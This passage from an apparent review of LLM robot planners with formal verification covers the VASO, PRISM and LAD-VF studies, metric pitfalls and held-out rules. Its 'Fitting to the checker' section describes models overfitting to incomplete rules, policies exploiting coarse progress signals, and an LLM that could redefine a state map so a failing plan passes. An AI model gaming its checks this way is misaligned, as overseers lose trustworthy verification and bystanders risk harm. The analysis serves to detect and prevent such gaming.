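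The paper's printed map for the drone's altitude also looks wrong. The drone's commands count downward speed as positive, so a climb at 1 m/s is −1. The map adds up these speeds, so a drone that climbs at 1 m/s for ten seconds ends up at −10 m. With this map, no climb could break the 10 m limit. The checker did reject a plan for flying too high, so the software probably uses the correct sign.

For the Jackal, `speed()` returns the last speed the program commanded, not a measured speed. A proof that the speed stays below 0.5 m/s therefore covers only the commanded speed, and a robot rolling down a ramp could go faster.

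The researchers compared the automatic maps with hand-written ones and found that the final safety score differed by less than one percentage point. This suggests that serious mistakes were uncommon, but an average over many rules can hide a rule that goes untested because of a faulty map. Each robot has only a few propositions, so an engineer can write the maps for the safety rules by hand and reuse them for every skill.

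### Copying a large planner into a small one

A robot without a reliable network connection needs a planner that runs on board. *Distilling On-device Language Models for Robot Planning with Minimal Human Intervention* (Ravichandran, Hounie and colleagues, 2025) trains one to imitate a larger model. In its system, PRISM, GPT-4o invents places and tasks and describes them in text. PRISM hides part of each place and reveals more as the larger model explores it while attempting the task. If the larger model finishes within a fixed number of steps, PRISM keeps the whole sequence and trains a three-billion-parameter Llama model to choose the same actions.

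The researchers did this for three existing planners:

| Planner | Small model before | Small model after | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPINE, for mapping and exploration | 14% | 92% | 98% |
| SayCan, for moving blocks and bowls | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| LLM-Planner, for household tasks | 2% | 16% | 16% |

The small model needs less than 5 GB of memory. It came close to GPT-4o on all three and matched it where GPT-4o did badly. With SPINE, which ran on a real wheeled robot and drone, the gap was larger when the robot had to explore. On fully specified exploration tasks, the small model succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 100% for GPT-4o.

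PRISM's filter removes only the runs that don't finish in time, so it would keep a run in which the planner drove past a person without stopping, and the small model would learn to do the same. An engineer could add a model checker or a monitor to the filter, but as with Robo-Instruct, the small model would still be a neural network, so a proof about its training examples wouldn't cover what it writes afterward.

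A proof about a complete program is equally valid whether a small model or GPT-4o wrote the program. But PRISM's planners choose one action at a time when they explore, so only a monitor can check them. Without a proof or a monitor, the engineer has only a measured failure rate. If 2% of new programs break a rule, a robot that runs 50 of them a week will run about one that breaks a rule each week.

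When the robot checks every program before running it, training helps mainly by reducing retries. If attempts are independent, the robot needs 1.7 attempts on average when 60% of programs pass and 1.1 when 90% pass. Fewer retries save time, but the programs the robot runs have passed the same check in either case.

### A robot that never moves

A program that does nothing would score well on compliance in these studies. In the 2023 study, only three of the 15 rules require the car to move, so a controller that always stops would satisfy the other 12, or 80%, more than the 60% the model scored before fine-tuning. Under VASO's rules, an idle Jackal would satisfy three of five, and an idle drone would satisfy five of six.

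| Study | Reports compliance with rules | Reports task success |
|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* | Yes | No |
| LAD-VF | Yes | No |
| VASO | Yes | Yes, in simulation |
| PRISM | Not in its main results | Yes |

VASO's local rules are useful because the ones that require movement give some protection, but these are still easy to satisfy. The drone's rule only requires its speed to be above zero at some point, so a drone that hops once and lands would satisfy it without flying a square.

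Tests of neural policies show that collision avoidance and task success can differ widely. *SafeDojo* (2026) compares OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA, with AEGIS, a method that adds a safety layer. On one long task, OpenVLA-OFT avoided collisions in 86% of runs and succeeded in 38%. AEGIS avoided collisions in every run but never succeeded, a failure that collision avoidance alone would not reveal. On a different task, AEGIS raised collision avoidance from 64% to 100% while success stayed at 82%, so improving safety doesn't always reduce success.

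Combining task completion and safety into one score can also hide problems. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) scores robots on how much of a household task they complete, then lowers the score for unsafe actions. One policy scored 0.483 on preparing a packed lunch both before and after this adjustment, although it averaged 0.6 safety violations. A failed run has no points left to deduct, so the violations did not change the score. The study therefore reports the number of violations separately.

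The most useful single figure is the share of runs that both complete the task and break no rule. The separate success and safety rates don't determine this share. If 80% of runs succeed and 90% are safe, between 70% and 80% do both.

### Fitting to the checker

A success rate can miss problems, because programs can complete the task and satisfy every written rule while losing precautions that nobody wrote down. This appears to have happened in the 2023 study. For a left turn at a traffic light, the original model's instructions were to wait for the green arrow and then for oncoming traffic to clear. The printed version of the resulting controller also stops for pedestrians. After fine-tuning, the instructions were to stop if the arrow isn't green and turn left if it is. The new controller doesn't check for cars or pedestrians.

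The original controller broke one of the 15 rules, and the new one satisfied all of them. The rules about oncoming cars apply only when the arrow isn't green. The general pedestrian rule requires the car to stop eventually, which it does when the arrow changes. A driver would still want the car to wait for someone on the crossing. This single example shows how training can remove a sensible step if the checker doesn't reward it.

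*Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* accepts some overfitting to driving, arguing that this gives stronger guarantees that the outputs satisfy critical rules. The argument is reasonable for overfitting to driving vocabulary but poor when the rules are incomplete, because the model then also overfits to what the rules leave out.

The same thing happens with other kinds of feedback. In *EvoVLA*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe robot policies that exploit coarse progress signals in long tasks, appearing to make good progress without finishing. Luo and colleagues warn that in physical systems, a scoring error can reinforce a faulty action, which the robot then carries out.

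In VASO, the language model may revise the state map as well as the plan template when a plan fails, so it could make a failing plan pass by changing what `people_observed` means. The small difference between automatic and hand-written maps suggests this was uncommon, but an engineer can prevent it by freezing the map before optimization starts and letting the model edit only the template.

### Rules the training never used

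Testing on new tasks doesn't detect overfitting to the checker if the rules stay the same. The left-turn controller would pass any number of new tasks under those 15 rules. An engineer can test for this overfitting by keeping some rules out of training and using them only for evaluation.

None of these studies does quite this. The 2023 study and VASO used new tasks with the same rules. LAD-VF used new rules but put them in the prompt. Its fine-tuned comparison model did much worse on the indoor robot than on the robot it had been trained for. Fitting to the checker could explain the drop, but so could the change of robot.

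The held-out rules have to be rules that a good program would satisfy even when they aren't stated. The single pick-up rule is a bad choice because a model cannot infer that the user wants only one object. It would be better to train on `G(person_observed → X stop)` and hold out the version that keeps the robot stopped until the corridor is clear. Suppose training raises compliance with the first rule from 60% to 95%. If compliance with the second rises from 40% to 80%, the model has probably learned something general about waiting for people, but if it stays at 40%, the model has learned only to insert one stop.

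The final check before the robot runs a program should still enforce the rules held out of training. As with simulator tests, an engineer who uses these rules to choose between versions of a model needs new held-out rules for the next evaluation.
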